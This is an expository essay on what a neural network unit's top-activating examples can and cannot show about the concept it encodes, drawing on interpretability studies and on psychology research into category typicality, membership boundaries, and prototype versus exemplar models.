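# What top-activating examples can and cannot reveal about a learned concept

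## What is a top-activating example, and what is it used to show?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so the people who build a network generally do not know what its intermediate quantities represent. Interpretability researchers try to find out. One of their most common methods is to take one intermediate quantity, search a large collection of inputs for the few that make it largest, called its top-activating examples, and look at what those examples have in common. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this search, together with a variant in which researchers generate the maximising input themselves, the most prominent approach to interpreting single neurons.

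### Units and activations

Here, a unit is any single quantity inside a network that a researcher interprets on its own. Its activation is its value for a given input, or for one part of that input.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a network that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of weights that covers 7 by 7 pixels. The network slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum at every position and replaces negative results with zero. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, which holds one activation per position. Researchers who want one number per image usually take the grid's highest value or its average. Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's channels, and their own channels can respond to textures, parts of objects and whole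 objects. One channel in the fifth layer responds to grass. The nine image patches that activate it most strongly seem to have little in common, since the objects in the foreground differ. Zeiler and Fergus found the grass only by tracing the activations back to the pixels responsible.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, provides an example for text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed it whole sentences and recorded the 768 numbers that its final layer produces for a marker at the start of each sentence. They treated each of the 768 as a neuron, so neuron 221, for example, has exactly one activation per sentence. Work on newer language models, such as *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), mostly uses "neuron" to mean a hidden unit in a model's MLP layers. These layers process text one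 token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so each neuron has an activation for every token, but this difference matters little for the procedure.

### From search corpus to description

The researcher begins by choosing a search corpus, the dataset in which to look. Zeiler and Fergus used the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One of the four corpora that Bolukbasi and colleagues used consists of 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The researcher then runs every input through the network, records the unit's activation each time, and sorts. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the search as a formula:

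$$x' = \underset{x \in \mathcal{I}}{\arg\max}\ \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the search corpus, $\phi(x)$ is the list of all activations in a layer for the input $x$, and $e_i$ is a list with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so the product of $\phi(x)$ and $e_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. In practice, researchers keep the inputs at or near the maximum, usually about ten to a hundred. Ten sentences are about one in every 16,000 in the Quora corpus.

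The next step is to look for a pattern in these examples. The Quora sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 include questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted any property shared by at least three of the ten sentences as a pattern, whether it was a topic, a wording or merely a similar length. The last step is to write a short description of what the unit responds to. For neuron 221 it might be "questions about what a song means". That description would have been premature, because the neuron's top examples from Wikipedia had nothing to do with songs.

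A person or a model can write the description. For example, Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing units, has a page for one unit of the language model Qwen3-32B, which a Gemini model described with the single word "clamping". The page also shows the corpus, which is 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens.

"Top" refers to a rank, so every unit has a top ten, even one with no particular preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a method for image networks, therefore also compares each activation with the unit's median, because the ratio is low for some top-ranked images. The wording of a description can also go beyond the evidence. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system in which several language-model agents write descriptions together, instructs them to begin each sentence with a phrase such as "This neuron activates when". Such a sentence states a condition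 for the neuron to activate at all, but the evidence is a list of the inputs that activate it most strongly, and sorting inputs by activation does not support that inference.

### Why researchers read sparse autoencoder latents in the same way

Top examples do not always share one pattern. Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to seemingly unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected that the model had more things to represent than it had neurons, and that it represented each thing with its own combination of neurons.

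Their remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions are called latents. For each token, the rewriting has the form

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of neuron activations, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ says how much of that direction is present. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion such lists, and the version they studied most closely has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons.

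A latent's activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is one number per token, so the same sorting works on it as on any other unit. The sorting is also more necessary for latents, because the training uses no labels. A new latent has only an index number, and somebody has to look at inputs to find out what it might represent.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) questions whether a second network was necessary, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence of polysemantic neurons, including the neuron for cats and cars.

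### How the practice developed

The idea of asking what excites a single unit may come from neuroscience. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, cites Hubel and Wiesel, who sorted cells in the visual cortex of cats by what the cells responded to. The practice was established in artificial networks by late 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus printed the top nine activations for a sample of channels. A month later, Szegedy and colleagues cited several earlier users of the method. They applied it to handwritten digits and photographs and found that the top images for a unit shared many properties, but they also doubted whether single units were the right thing to examine.

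In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 visual concepts appears. For each channel, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over every position in every image, and marked the regions above it. They then compared those regions with the ones people had labelled with a given concept, such as lamp. The score is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover, and a channel that scored above 0.04 counted as a detector for the concept. Researchers had by then reported detectors for table lamps and bicycle wheels, among others.

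This is a stricter test than looking at a page of pictures, because lamps that don't push the channel above its threshold lower the score. But 0.04 is a lenient cut-off. A channel whose marked regions all fell on lamps would pass even if they covered barely more than 4% of the lamp area in the dataset. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. This supports their comparisons between networks more than it supports the label on any one channel.

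They also asked people to check the labels. Raters saw 15 images per channel, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and decided whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of one network, people had found 194 of the 256 channels interpretable. For those channels, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. Both the labels and the check drew on the strongest activations, so the result provides little evidence about a unit's weaker activations.

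In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, inspecting neurons by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-4 also scored the descriptions, and most of them scored poorly.

Researchers still use top-activating examples despite these results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) picked neurons for safety work partly by their top-activating passages, along with automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron contributes to the output.

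Researchers use top-activating examples for practical reasons. The search takes little computation, because one pass over the corpus finds the top examples for every unit, with no labels or further training. The examples are also real images or sentences, whereas synthetic maximising images need careful tuning for each network, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that they helped people no more than natural ones did. People can often spot a pattern in the top examples within seconds, which is useful when there are thousands of units to examine.

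### Four things to know about a unit

A person who asks what a unit represents may want to know any of the following:

1. which inputs excite it most;
2. which inputs are cases for it at all, and where the cases stop;
3. how its activation is graded between the strongest cases and the inputs that are not cases;
4. what it does to the network's output.

Top-activating examples directly show what excites a unit most, at least in the corpus searched. Experimental evidence suggests that people can use this information. Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that excited it least, then asked which of two new images would excite it more. With natural images, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But those two new images also came from the extremes of the unit's range. Performance fell sharply when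 the experimenters chose less extreme pairs, so knowing what excites a unit most told participants little about how its response varies between the extremes.

Finding the limits of what a latent responds to requires different tests. Bricken and colleagues distinguished two. A latent is specific to a context if the context is usually present when the latent is active, and sensitive to it if the latent is usually active when the context is present. One of their latents responds to text in Arabic script. When it is strongly active, the text is almost always in Arabic script, but it is often inactive on the prefix that corresponds to the English "the", where a different latent is active instead. A list of its highest activations could consist entirely of Arabic text and give a reader no reason to suspect that the latent often misses this prefix.

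Top-activating examples are even less direct evidence of a unit's effect on the output, because the sorting uses only what goes into the unit. OpenAI acknowledges this in its summary with the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or might be counting sentences. Researchers usually test the effect by ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation, normally with zero, and measuring how the output changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, as the latent's description suggests.

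The text that activates a neuron and the neuron's effect on the output do not always match so well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron pushes towards "John" when its activation is negative, so a list sorted from highest activation to lowest would put the relevant passages at the bottom.

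The issue here is how far we can answer the last three questions from top-activating examples. Psychologists have faced a similar issue with people, who readily name the best examples of a category such as birds or furniture but are much less certain what else belongs to it. The hypothesis that units in a network resemble human categories in this way still has to be tested, but the human evidence is older and shows what a gap between a category's best examples and its full membership can look like.

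## Do the most typical members of a human category reveal where it ends?

Much of the older work on categories in philosophy, psychology, linguistics and anthropology assumed that a category has a definition, a short list of features shared by all its members and nothing else. On this view, every member belongs to the category equally, and a few examples would reveal a lot because each would have all the defining features. In the 1970s, the Berkeley psychologist Eleanor Rosch and several others collected evidence that everyday categories such as fruit and furniture do not work like this.

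### How people rate the members of a category

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) analysed 209 students' ratings of 50 to 60 items in each of ten categories, including birds, fruit, vehicles and furniture. The students rated items from 1 to 7, with 1 meaning a very good example of their idea of the category. Psychologists use the term "typicality" for how good an example of a category people judge an item to be. Most English speakers, for instance, consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

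The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them at random into two halves, the average ratings of the halves correlated at 0.97 or higher. The students agreed most about the best examples. In nine of the ten categories, 95% of them gave the top-ranked item a rating of 1.

The other end of the scale is harder to interpret because the instructions told students to give a 7 to an item that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". An item with an average near 7 could therefore be a poor example or not a member. The ratings measure how good an example an item is, so they can't show on their own where the category ends. Rosch was aware of this ambiguity, and later ran an experiment to check that her findings on how category names affect people's responses did not arise merely because people rejected the poor examples as members.

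### What typical members have in common

To explain why some members of a category are more typical than others, Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, tested an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argued that the things a word refers to need not share any one feature. They may instead resemble each other as relatives do, each sharing features with some of the others. If letters stand for features, the members might be AB, BC, CD and DE.

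Rosch and Mervis took 20 items from each of six categories, covering the whole range of typicality. They gave 400 students the names of six items each and 90 seconds per item to write down its attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and added ones that students had listed for one item but that were plainly true of another. The family resemblance score of an item $x$ is

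$$F(x) = \sum_{a \in A(x)} n(a)$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of attributes credited to $x$ and $n(a)$ is the number of items in the category, from 1 to 20, that have attribute $a$. An attribute that 15 of the vehicles have adds 15 to the score of each of them, and an attribute that only one vehicle has adds 1.

The ranking by this score closely matched the ranking by typicality. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, and they hardly changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithm of $n(a)$ instead. This suggests that typical members are the ones that share their attributes with many other members of the category.

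Rosch and Mervis then counted how many attributes the five most typical items in each category had in common, and did the same for the five least typical.

| Category | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 36 | 2 |
| Clothing | 21 | 0 |
| Fruit | 16 | 0 |
| Furniture | 13 | 2 |
| Weapon | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 3 | 0 |

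The five most typical vehicles were car, truck, bus, motorcycle and train, and the five least typical were horse, blimp, skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. No category had more than one attribute that was true of all 20 of its items, and two categories had none. Someone who looked only at the top five vehicles could therefore name 36 attributes they share, but at least 35 of these would be false of some other vehicle on the list.

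Rosch and Mervis often met people who, on hearing about their results, insisted that the members of a category have many attributes in common, even when they could not name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear the category's name, and that these do have many attributes in common. They called this impression an illusion of common elements. A researcher who looks for what a unit's top-activating examples share could be misled in a similar way.

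The size of the illusion depends on the category. Rosch and Mervis ran a further experiment with pictures of cars, trucks, airplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, which are narrower categories than vehicle or furniture. These categories had many more attributes that were true of every member. Typicality still correlated with family resemblance, at 0.94 for cars and 0.69 for lamps. The best examples of a chair are therefore a better guide to chairs in general than the best examples of furniture are to furniture. A person who sees only the best examples may not be able to tell whether they come from a narrow category or a broad one.

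Typical members also tend to have fewer ties to other categories. Rosch and Mervis asked another 400 students to write down three categories for each item, and scored how far the intended category dominated the alternatives. This score's correlation with typicality ranged from 0.67 for vegetables to 0.83 for furniture. Typical members are therefore good for teaching somebody what a word means, but they lie far from the boundaries between categories.

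### Where people disagree about membership

To find where a category ends, researchers have to ask about membership directly. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 Princeton students 540 item-category pairs, such as apple and fruit, and asked whether each item belonged to the category. The same students answered again in a second session, and 24 others rated how typical the items were.

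The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers the second time. According to a textbook passage quoted in the online essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, students changed 22% of their answers for intermediate items and under 3% for the best examples and clear non-members. Carelessness would not produce that pattern, because careless students would also have changed their answers about chairs.

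McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundary. If so, membership is graded, from 0 for a clear non-member to 1 for a clear member. Researchers usually measure an item's degree of membership by the share of people who say it belongs to the category.

The percentage of people who place an item in a category can have two explanations. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, supposes that 60% of people call chess a sport. Each person might be unsure and say yes with a probability of 0.6, or 60% might firmly believe that chess is a sport and 40% that it is not. The repeated sessions suggest a mixture of the two. People changed their own answers less often than they disagreed with each other, so some of the disagreement is stable, but they changed them too often for all of it to be stable.

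Another possibility is that the boundary is sharp but people do not know where it is. Some philosophers defend this view of vague words, and some psychologists think that people believe in a hidden essence that settles such cases. Hampton finds little evidence for this possibility. In his 2004 experiment, people who had judged an item to be an intermediate case chose a reason for that judgment. Their choices divided evenly between ignorance, ambiguity, and uncertainty over whether the category was meant broadly or narrowly. They chose ignorance mostly for biological categories such as birds and fruit. This suggests that ignorance is not the whole explanation, but it is evidence about what people think they are doing, which is weaker than evidence that no sharp boundary exists.

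Whichever explanation is right, the disagreement was about moderately typical items. If McCloskey and Glucksberg had asked only about highly typical items, they would have found almost no disagreement and had no reason to suspect a fuzzy boundary.

### The case for keeping typicality and membership apart

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith argued that an item's typicality does not measure its degree of membership in a category. According to Hampton's account of their 1997 paper, their main argument is that a robin and a penguin are both indisputably birds, so both have a membership of 1, yet the robin is more typical. They also concluded that different psychological processes underlie typicality and membership.

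They also argued that typicality has no upper limit. A perfect apple that is also perfectly red is an even better example of a red apple than of an apple, and if it is round and shiny too, it is a better example still of a round, shiny, red apple. Membership cannot go on rising like this, because it stops at 1. (For some words, such as "bully", typicality seems to increase with distance towards an extreme, which raises issues of its own.)

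An older argument of theirs concerns combined categories. *Typicality and Compositionality* (Hampton and Jönsson, 2012) explains it with the guppy, which is a poor example of a pet or a fish but an excellent example of a pet fish. Something can therefore be more typical of the combination than of either part. Membership should not work this way, because any pet fish must be both a pet and a fish. Later researchers found that guppies do not produce this effect, though plenty of other examples do.

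Hans Kamp and Barbara Partee came to a similar conclusion in 1995 from a problem in logic. Suppose a man is tall to degree 0.5. In fuzzy logic, "he is tall and he is not tall" then also has a truth value of 0.5, although a contradiction should have a value of 0. Kamp and Partee proposed considering all the acceptable ways to draw a sharp line. If the line for "tall" can fall anywhere between 170 and 180 cm, a man of 172 cm is above it in a fifth of the cases, so his degree of membership is 0.2. He is never both above and below the same line, so the contradiction is false in every case. But men of 190 and 200 cm are above the line wherever it falls, so both have a membership of 1. The method therefore can't distinguish which of them is the better example, and typicality needs a separate explanation.

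*What some concepts might not be* (Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman, 1983) reports the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with inferring a category's boundaries from typicality. They repeated Rosch's rating task with categories that seem to have exact definitions, such as odd numbers, even numbers and plane geometry figures, alongside the usual sports, vehicles, fruit and vegetables. People rated some odd numbers as better examples than others, and participants in a second experiment were quicker to confirm that the better examples belonged to their category. The researchers then asked a new group whether membership of each category is a matter of degree. This group said that being an odd number is not, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others.

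People rate some odd numbers as more typical than others, even though the category has an exact boundary. Graded typicality ratings therefore do not show that a category's boundary is fuzzy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that a person may have both a concept, such as the definition of an odd number, and a separate procedure for quickly recognising its instances, and that the ratings reflect the procedure.

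### One scale, two curves

Hampton accepts that a penguin is fully a bird and less typical than a robin, but denies that this requires separate processes for judging membership and typicality. Both judgments can depend on the same quantity and still behave differently. In his example, the two highest notes on a piano are both clearly high, though one is higher than the other, and people need only pitch to judge both whether a note is high and which note is higher.

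In his threshold model, the underlying quantity is an item's similarity to the category:

$$T = t(\text{sim}), \qquad M = m(\text{sim})$$

$T$ is typicality and $M$ is the degree of membership. Neither falls as similarity increases. $T$ can keep rising, while $M$ starts near 0, climbs through a borderline region and levels off at 1. For Hampton's purposes, it makes little difference whether people judge similarity to one central summary of the category (a prototype model) or to many remembered members (an exemplar model).

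$M$ is S-shaped because the cut-off varies between people and occasions, even though a person may apply a sharp one on any one occasion. The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* illustrates this with cut-offs for "tall" that average 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of 170 cm would then count as tall about 2% of the time, one of 180 cm half the time, and one of 190 cm about 98% of the time, so $M$ would barely rise between 190 and 200 cm.

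The curve in this example never quite reaches 0 or 1. Hampton thinks this would offend common sense, because a robin would fall slightly short of being a bird and a mountain, which shares with furniture the property of being a physical object, would be furniture to some minute degree. He therefore offers a version that reaches both limits:

$$M = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S \le S_L \\ 2\left(\dfrac{S - S_L}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & \text{if } S_L < S \le S_T \\ 1 - 2\left(\dfrac{S_H - S}{S_H - S_L}\right)^2 & \text{if } S_T < S < S_H \\ 1 & \text{if } S \ge S_H \end{cases}$$

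$S$ is similarity, $S_L$ and $S_H$ are the lower and upper ends of the borderline region, and $S_T$ is their midpoint, where membership $M$ is 0.5. If the region runs from 3 to 7, an item with a similarity of 4 has a membership of 0.125, and one at 6 has a membership of 0.875. Items at 8, 9 and 10 all have a membership of 1.

### How well the model fits

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, tested the idea on McCloskey and Glucksberg's own data, using 482 items in 17 categories. This was a fair test in one important respect, since different people had supplied the typicality ratings and the yes-or-no answers. After an adjustment for differences in how people had used the scale from one category to another, the best fit was

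$$z = -2.91 + 0.57\,T$$

where $T$ is the adjusted typicality on a scale of roughly 1 to 10, with 10 the most typical, and the normal distribution converts $z$ into the probability that a person says yes. The predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.93, which corresponds to 86% of the variation. Clear members and clear non-members make such a fit look better than it is, because almost any theory would get them right. Hampton therefore repeated the comparison on the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people had accepted. The correlation was still 0.85.

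That is good support for a link between typicality and membership, but 36 items were more than two standard errors from the curve, compared with about 22 expected if errors were normally distributed. Appearance seems to count for more in judgements of typicality, and technical knowledge for more in judgements of membership, which would explain many of the exceptions. Whales, porpoises and seals were rated more typical of fish than their low acceptance rates would predict, and tomatoes and olives were rated less typical of fruit than their high acceptance rates would predict. The relationship was especially weak for fish, where items with typicality ratings between 5 and 6 had acceptance rates from 20% to 90%.

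Hampton's 2007 paper explicitly sets aside some other objections, including people's belief in hidden essences and experiments in which people's typicality judgements don't match how they categorise. In one of several such experiments reported by Lance Rips, people imagined a round object halfway in size between the largest American quarter and the smallest pizza. Across a set of such cases, 63% of answers put the object in the more variable category, such as pizza, but 69% judged it more similar to the less variable one. Hampton had replied in 1998 that an object may need to be much more similar to a typical quarter to count as a quarter than it needs to be to a typical pizza to count as a pizza. This seems right, and it requires only that different categories have different thresholds.

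Hampton had more trouble explaining responses to a story in which hazardous chemicals turn a bird-like creature into an insect-like one. People judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton criticised the design, partly because participants disagreed widely, but conceded that the normal link between similarity and membership may not hold in unusual cases like this. The threshold model is therefore best seen as a good approximation for familiar categories. It does not establish that membership always depends on the same similarity as typicality, and Hampton does not apply it to concepts with explicit definitions, such as prime numbers.

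### A worked example

We can use the fitted curve to calculate what typical items reveal about a boundary. The table below compares it with those for two invented categories, one narrower and one broader. Each figure is the probability that a person says the item belongs.

| Typicality | Hampton's fitted curve | Narrower category | Broader category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
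| 9 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

(The narrower category has $z = 1.5(T - 7.5)$ and the broader one has $z = 0.57(T - 3)$.)

The share of people who accept an item as a member falls to one half at a typicality of about 5.1 on the fitted curve, 7.5 in the narrower category and 3 in the broader one. A person who sees only items rated 9 or higher has almost no chance of telling the three apart. If 30 people judged an item with a typicality of 9, an average of 0.4 of them would reject it on the fitted curve and in the narrower category, and 0.01 in the broader one. All 30 would accept most such items in all three cases.

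Adding more items from the top would help very little. The useful items are rated between about 4 and 8, where the three columns differ by as much as 0.95. The person also couldn't infer the boundary from another category, because the 50% point in McCloskey and Glucksberg's data varied noticeably between categories before Hampton adjusted for it. He attributes much of this variation to the proportion of non-members in each list, which is another reason not to treat a position on the typicality scale as a fixed boundary.

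### What would follow for a unit in a network

None of this evidence concerns networks. But suppose that a unit's activation rises with similarity to something, as typicality does in a human category, and that inputs count as cases of its concept according to a curve like $M$. Its top-activating examples would then lie on the flat part of the curve. The ten Quora questions that activate the unit most could all be clear cases whether its concept covers a hundred questions in that corpus or ten thousand.

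To find the boundary, a researcher would have to look at weaker activations. If Hampton is right about human categories, and units behave similarly, going far enough down the ranking should reach the region where membership falls. If Osherson and Smith are right, membership may depend on something the ranking does not track, and non-members could rank above members, much as people rate whales as surprisingly typical fish.

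A unit's limits are also harder to study than a human category's. McCloskey and Glucksberg could locate the disputed region because they asked people a second question, whether each item belongs. A unit only outputs an activation, so a researcher has to decide what counts as membership before looking for its limits. For example, the threshold that Bau and colleagues set gives every channel a boundary but is not evidence that the channel already had one.

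A gradual decline in activation would not show that the boundary is fuzzy, either. A unit might respond to every odd number and no even number, but respond more strongly to 3 than to 447.

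## Can a few central members stand in for a whole category?

Hampton's threshold model does not specify whether people compare an item with one central summary of the category, as in a prototype model, or with many remembered members, as in an exemplar model. This difference is important for someone who has seen only a few central members and wants to infer what else belongs.

Even if people use prototypes, a category's central members may not be enough to represent it, because a prototype is not the same as a best example. Hampton points out in *Concepts as Prototypes* that apples can be red, green, brown or yellow, but an apple with all of these colours would not have to be typical. He describes the prototype as an abstract summary of how the members of a category resemble each other and differ from non-members. In many mathematical versions, it is the average of all the members, including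 the unusual ones.

### The formulas

Suppose a person has to put an item $i$ into category A or category B. Hutchinson, Little and Osth (2026), in *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, set out standard versions of both models. The prototype model starts with the distance between the item and A's prototype:

$$d_{iA} = \sum_m w_m\,|x_{im} - P_{Am}|$$

Here $m$ runs over the dimensions on which items differ, such as length or brightness. The item's value on dimension $m$ is $x_{im}$, and the prototype's value is $P_{Am}$. The weight $w_m$ represents how much attention the person pays to that dimension, and the weights add up to 1. The probability that the person answers A is then

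$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{e^{-c\,d_{iA}}}{e^{-c\,d_{iA}} + e^{-c\,d_{iB}}}$$

The term $e^{-c\,d_{iA}}$ is the item's similarity to A's prototype. It is 1 when the distance is 0 and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. The constant $c$, called sensitivity, sets how quickly it falls. With $c = 1$, similarity is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2.

Medin and Schaffer published an influential exemplar model in 1978, and Robert Nosofsky extended it in 1986 as the generalised context model. It replaces each similarity to a prototype with a sum over all the remembered members of the category:

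$$P(A \mid i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in A} e^{-c\,d_{ij}}}{\sum_{j \in A} e^{-c\,d_{ij}} + \sum_{j \in B} e^{-c\,d_{ij}}}$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ between the item and member $j$ has the same form as before, with the member's values in place of the prototype's.

### Same centres, different boundaries

A small example shows how much the choice of model can matter. Suppose items differ only in their position on a line, and $c = 1$. Category A has members at −1, 0 and 1. The table gives three versions of category B, each with three members. In each version the average is 10 and one member is at 10, so the centres of the two categories never change. The boundary is the point at which both answers are equally likely.

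| Members of B | Boundary in the prototype model | Boundary in the exemplar model |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 6, 10, 14 | 5 | 3.7 |
| −6, 10, 26 | 5 | 5.7, and another at −3.7 |

The prototype model uses only the centres, so it always puts the boundary midway between them. In the exemplar model, spreading B out moves the boundary towards A. With the version of B in the second row, an item at 4 is 4 away from A's centre and 6 away from B's, so the prototype model gives an 88% chance that the person answers A. But B has a member at 6, only 2 away from the item, and the exemplar model puts the chance of A at 35%.

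The size of the shift depends on $c$. If $c$ is 0.1, the boundary in the second row is at 4.75. As $c$ grows, the boundary approaches 3.5, which is halfway between the nearest members of the two categories.

In the third row, B has an outlying member at −6, on the far side of A. The exemplar model therefore gives B two separate regions, one above 5.7 and one below −3.7. The prototype model gives B only the region above 5, so it assigns the member at −6 to A with a probability above 99.9%.

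Someone who knows only that 0 is central to A and 10 is central to B can't choose between these boundaries. They would also need to know which model applies and how the other members are spread. The boundary also depends on the competing category. If B's centre were at 6 instead of 10, A's boundary under the prototype model would move from 5 to 3 without any change in A. With no competing category, both formulas would give A a probability of 1 everywhere.

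### Does a wider category reach further?

A third way for a person to draw the boundary in this example is to fit a normal distribution to each category and ask which is more likely to have produced the item. An item at 3.5 is halfway between A's nearest member and the nearest member of the version of B in the second row. It is 3.5 standard deviations from A's centre but only 1.6 from B's, so this distributional model assigns it to B with 97% probability. The exemplar model favours A, at 60%, because A's other members are also close by.

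Stewart and Chater (2002), in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, showed 64 students circles with a dot somewhere on the edge. The position of the dot determined the category. Each category had eight members, and the standard deviation of their dot positions was 11 degrees in one category and 28 degrees in the other. After learning the members, students classified a new circle whose dot was exactly halfway between the nearest members of the two categories.

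Students who saw the members one at a time put the new circle in the wider category only 25% of the time, as an exemplar model predicts. A hint that one category was more spread out raised this to 37%. Other students, who saw all the members together on one sheet, chose the wider category 51% of the time without the hint and 74% with it, which fits the distributional model. Where people placed the boundary depended on how they had seen the members and whether a hint had drawn their attention to spread.

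Stewart and Chater suggest that people may switch between strategies, but acknowledge that seeing the members together could instead have changed what people learned about the spread. In later experiments, when they varied the relative spread of the categories, neither model could account for all the changes in people's answers.

People can pick up the spread of a set without any hint. *Relating categorization to set summary statistics perception* (Khayat and Hochstein, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which participants saw 12 items, such as circles of different sizes, for a tenth of a second each, then said which of two test items had been in the sequence. They tended to pick an item that matched the set's average, even when it was new and the other item had appeared. They also rejected new items more often when these were outside the set's range. Khayat and Hochstein found similar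 effects with categories of objects. People who see members from the whole range can therefore learn something about its limits that they couldn't learn from central members alone.

### The quarter and the pizza

Rips's experiment with quarters and pizzas concerns spread in categories people already know. People usually put a round object of intermediate size in the variable category, such as pizza, but judged it more similar to the fixed one, such as quarters. Thibaut and Dupont (1997), in *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, give example sizes of 1 inch for the largest quarter, 5 inches for the smallest pizza and 3 inches for the object.

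Both answers make sense. The object is 2 inches larger than any quarter, but all except the smallest pizzas differ from it by more than 2 inches, so it is closer in size to quarters overall. But the law fixes the size of a quarter, while somebody could make a 3-inch pizza. A person who knew only the usual sizes of quarters and pizzas, and not how much each is allowed to vary, would have no reason to treat the two categories differently.

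Later experiments only partly support Rips's conclusion that people do not base categorisation on similarity. Smith and Sloman closely repeated his procedure in 1994. Participants chose the variable category 67% of the time, close to Rips's figure, but their similarity choices were evenly split. When Smith and Sloman added a detail typical of the fixed category, such as a silver colour, the difference between the two judgements disappeared. Participants then put the object in the fixed category 77% of the time and judged it more similar to that category 74% of the time. According to Stewart and Chater, Smith and Sloman found a split between the two judgements only when participants had to explain their decisions aloud.

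Thibaut and Dupont found a much clearer split between classification and similarity judgements using invented shapes. Each shape had four legs, grouped as one and three in category A and as two and two in category B. Many shapes also had a conspicuous top part that was typical of their category. After learning the categories, participants judged new shapes that combined the legs of one category with the top of the other. In one condition, 10 of 11 participants classified almost all of these shapes by the legs but judged their similarity by the top. In another condition, each category included one such mixed shape during learning, and only 2 of 11 participants showed the split. Both groups classified by the legs, so the difference came from the similarity judgements.

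Thibaut and Dupont think that people use the same process for both judgements but apply it to different features. Nosofsky and Johansen make a related argument for exemplar models. In these models, similarity depends on context because people can change how much attention they pay to each dimension, represented by the weights $w_m$. This is a plausible reply to Rips, but it makes central members even less informative, because two people could agree on the most central members and still draw different boundaries if they attend to different features.

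### Do people use prototypes or remembered members?

By the 1990s, most laboratory results favoured exemplar models. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, argued that this was partly because of how the experiments were designed. Researchers usually gave people about four members per category, few enough to memorise easily, and tested the models only after long training.

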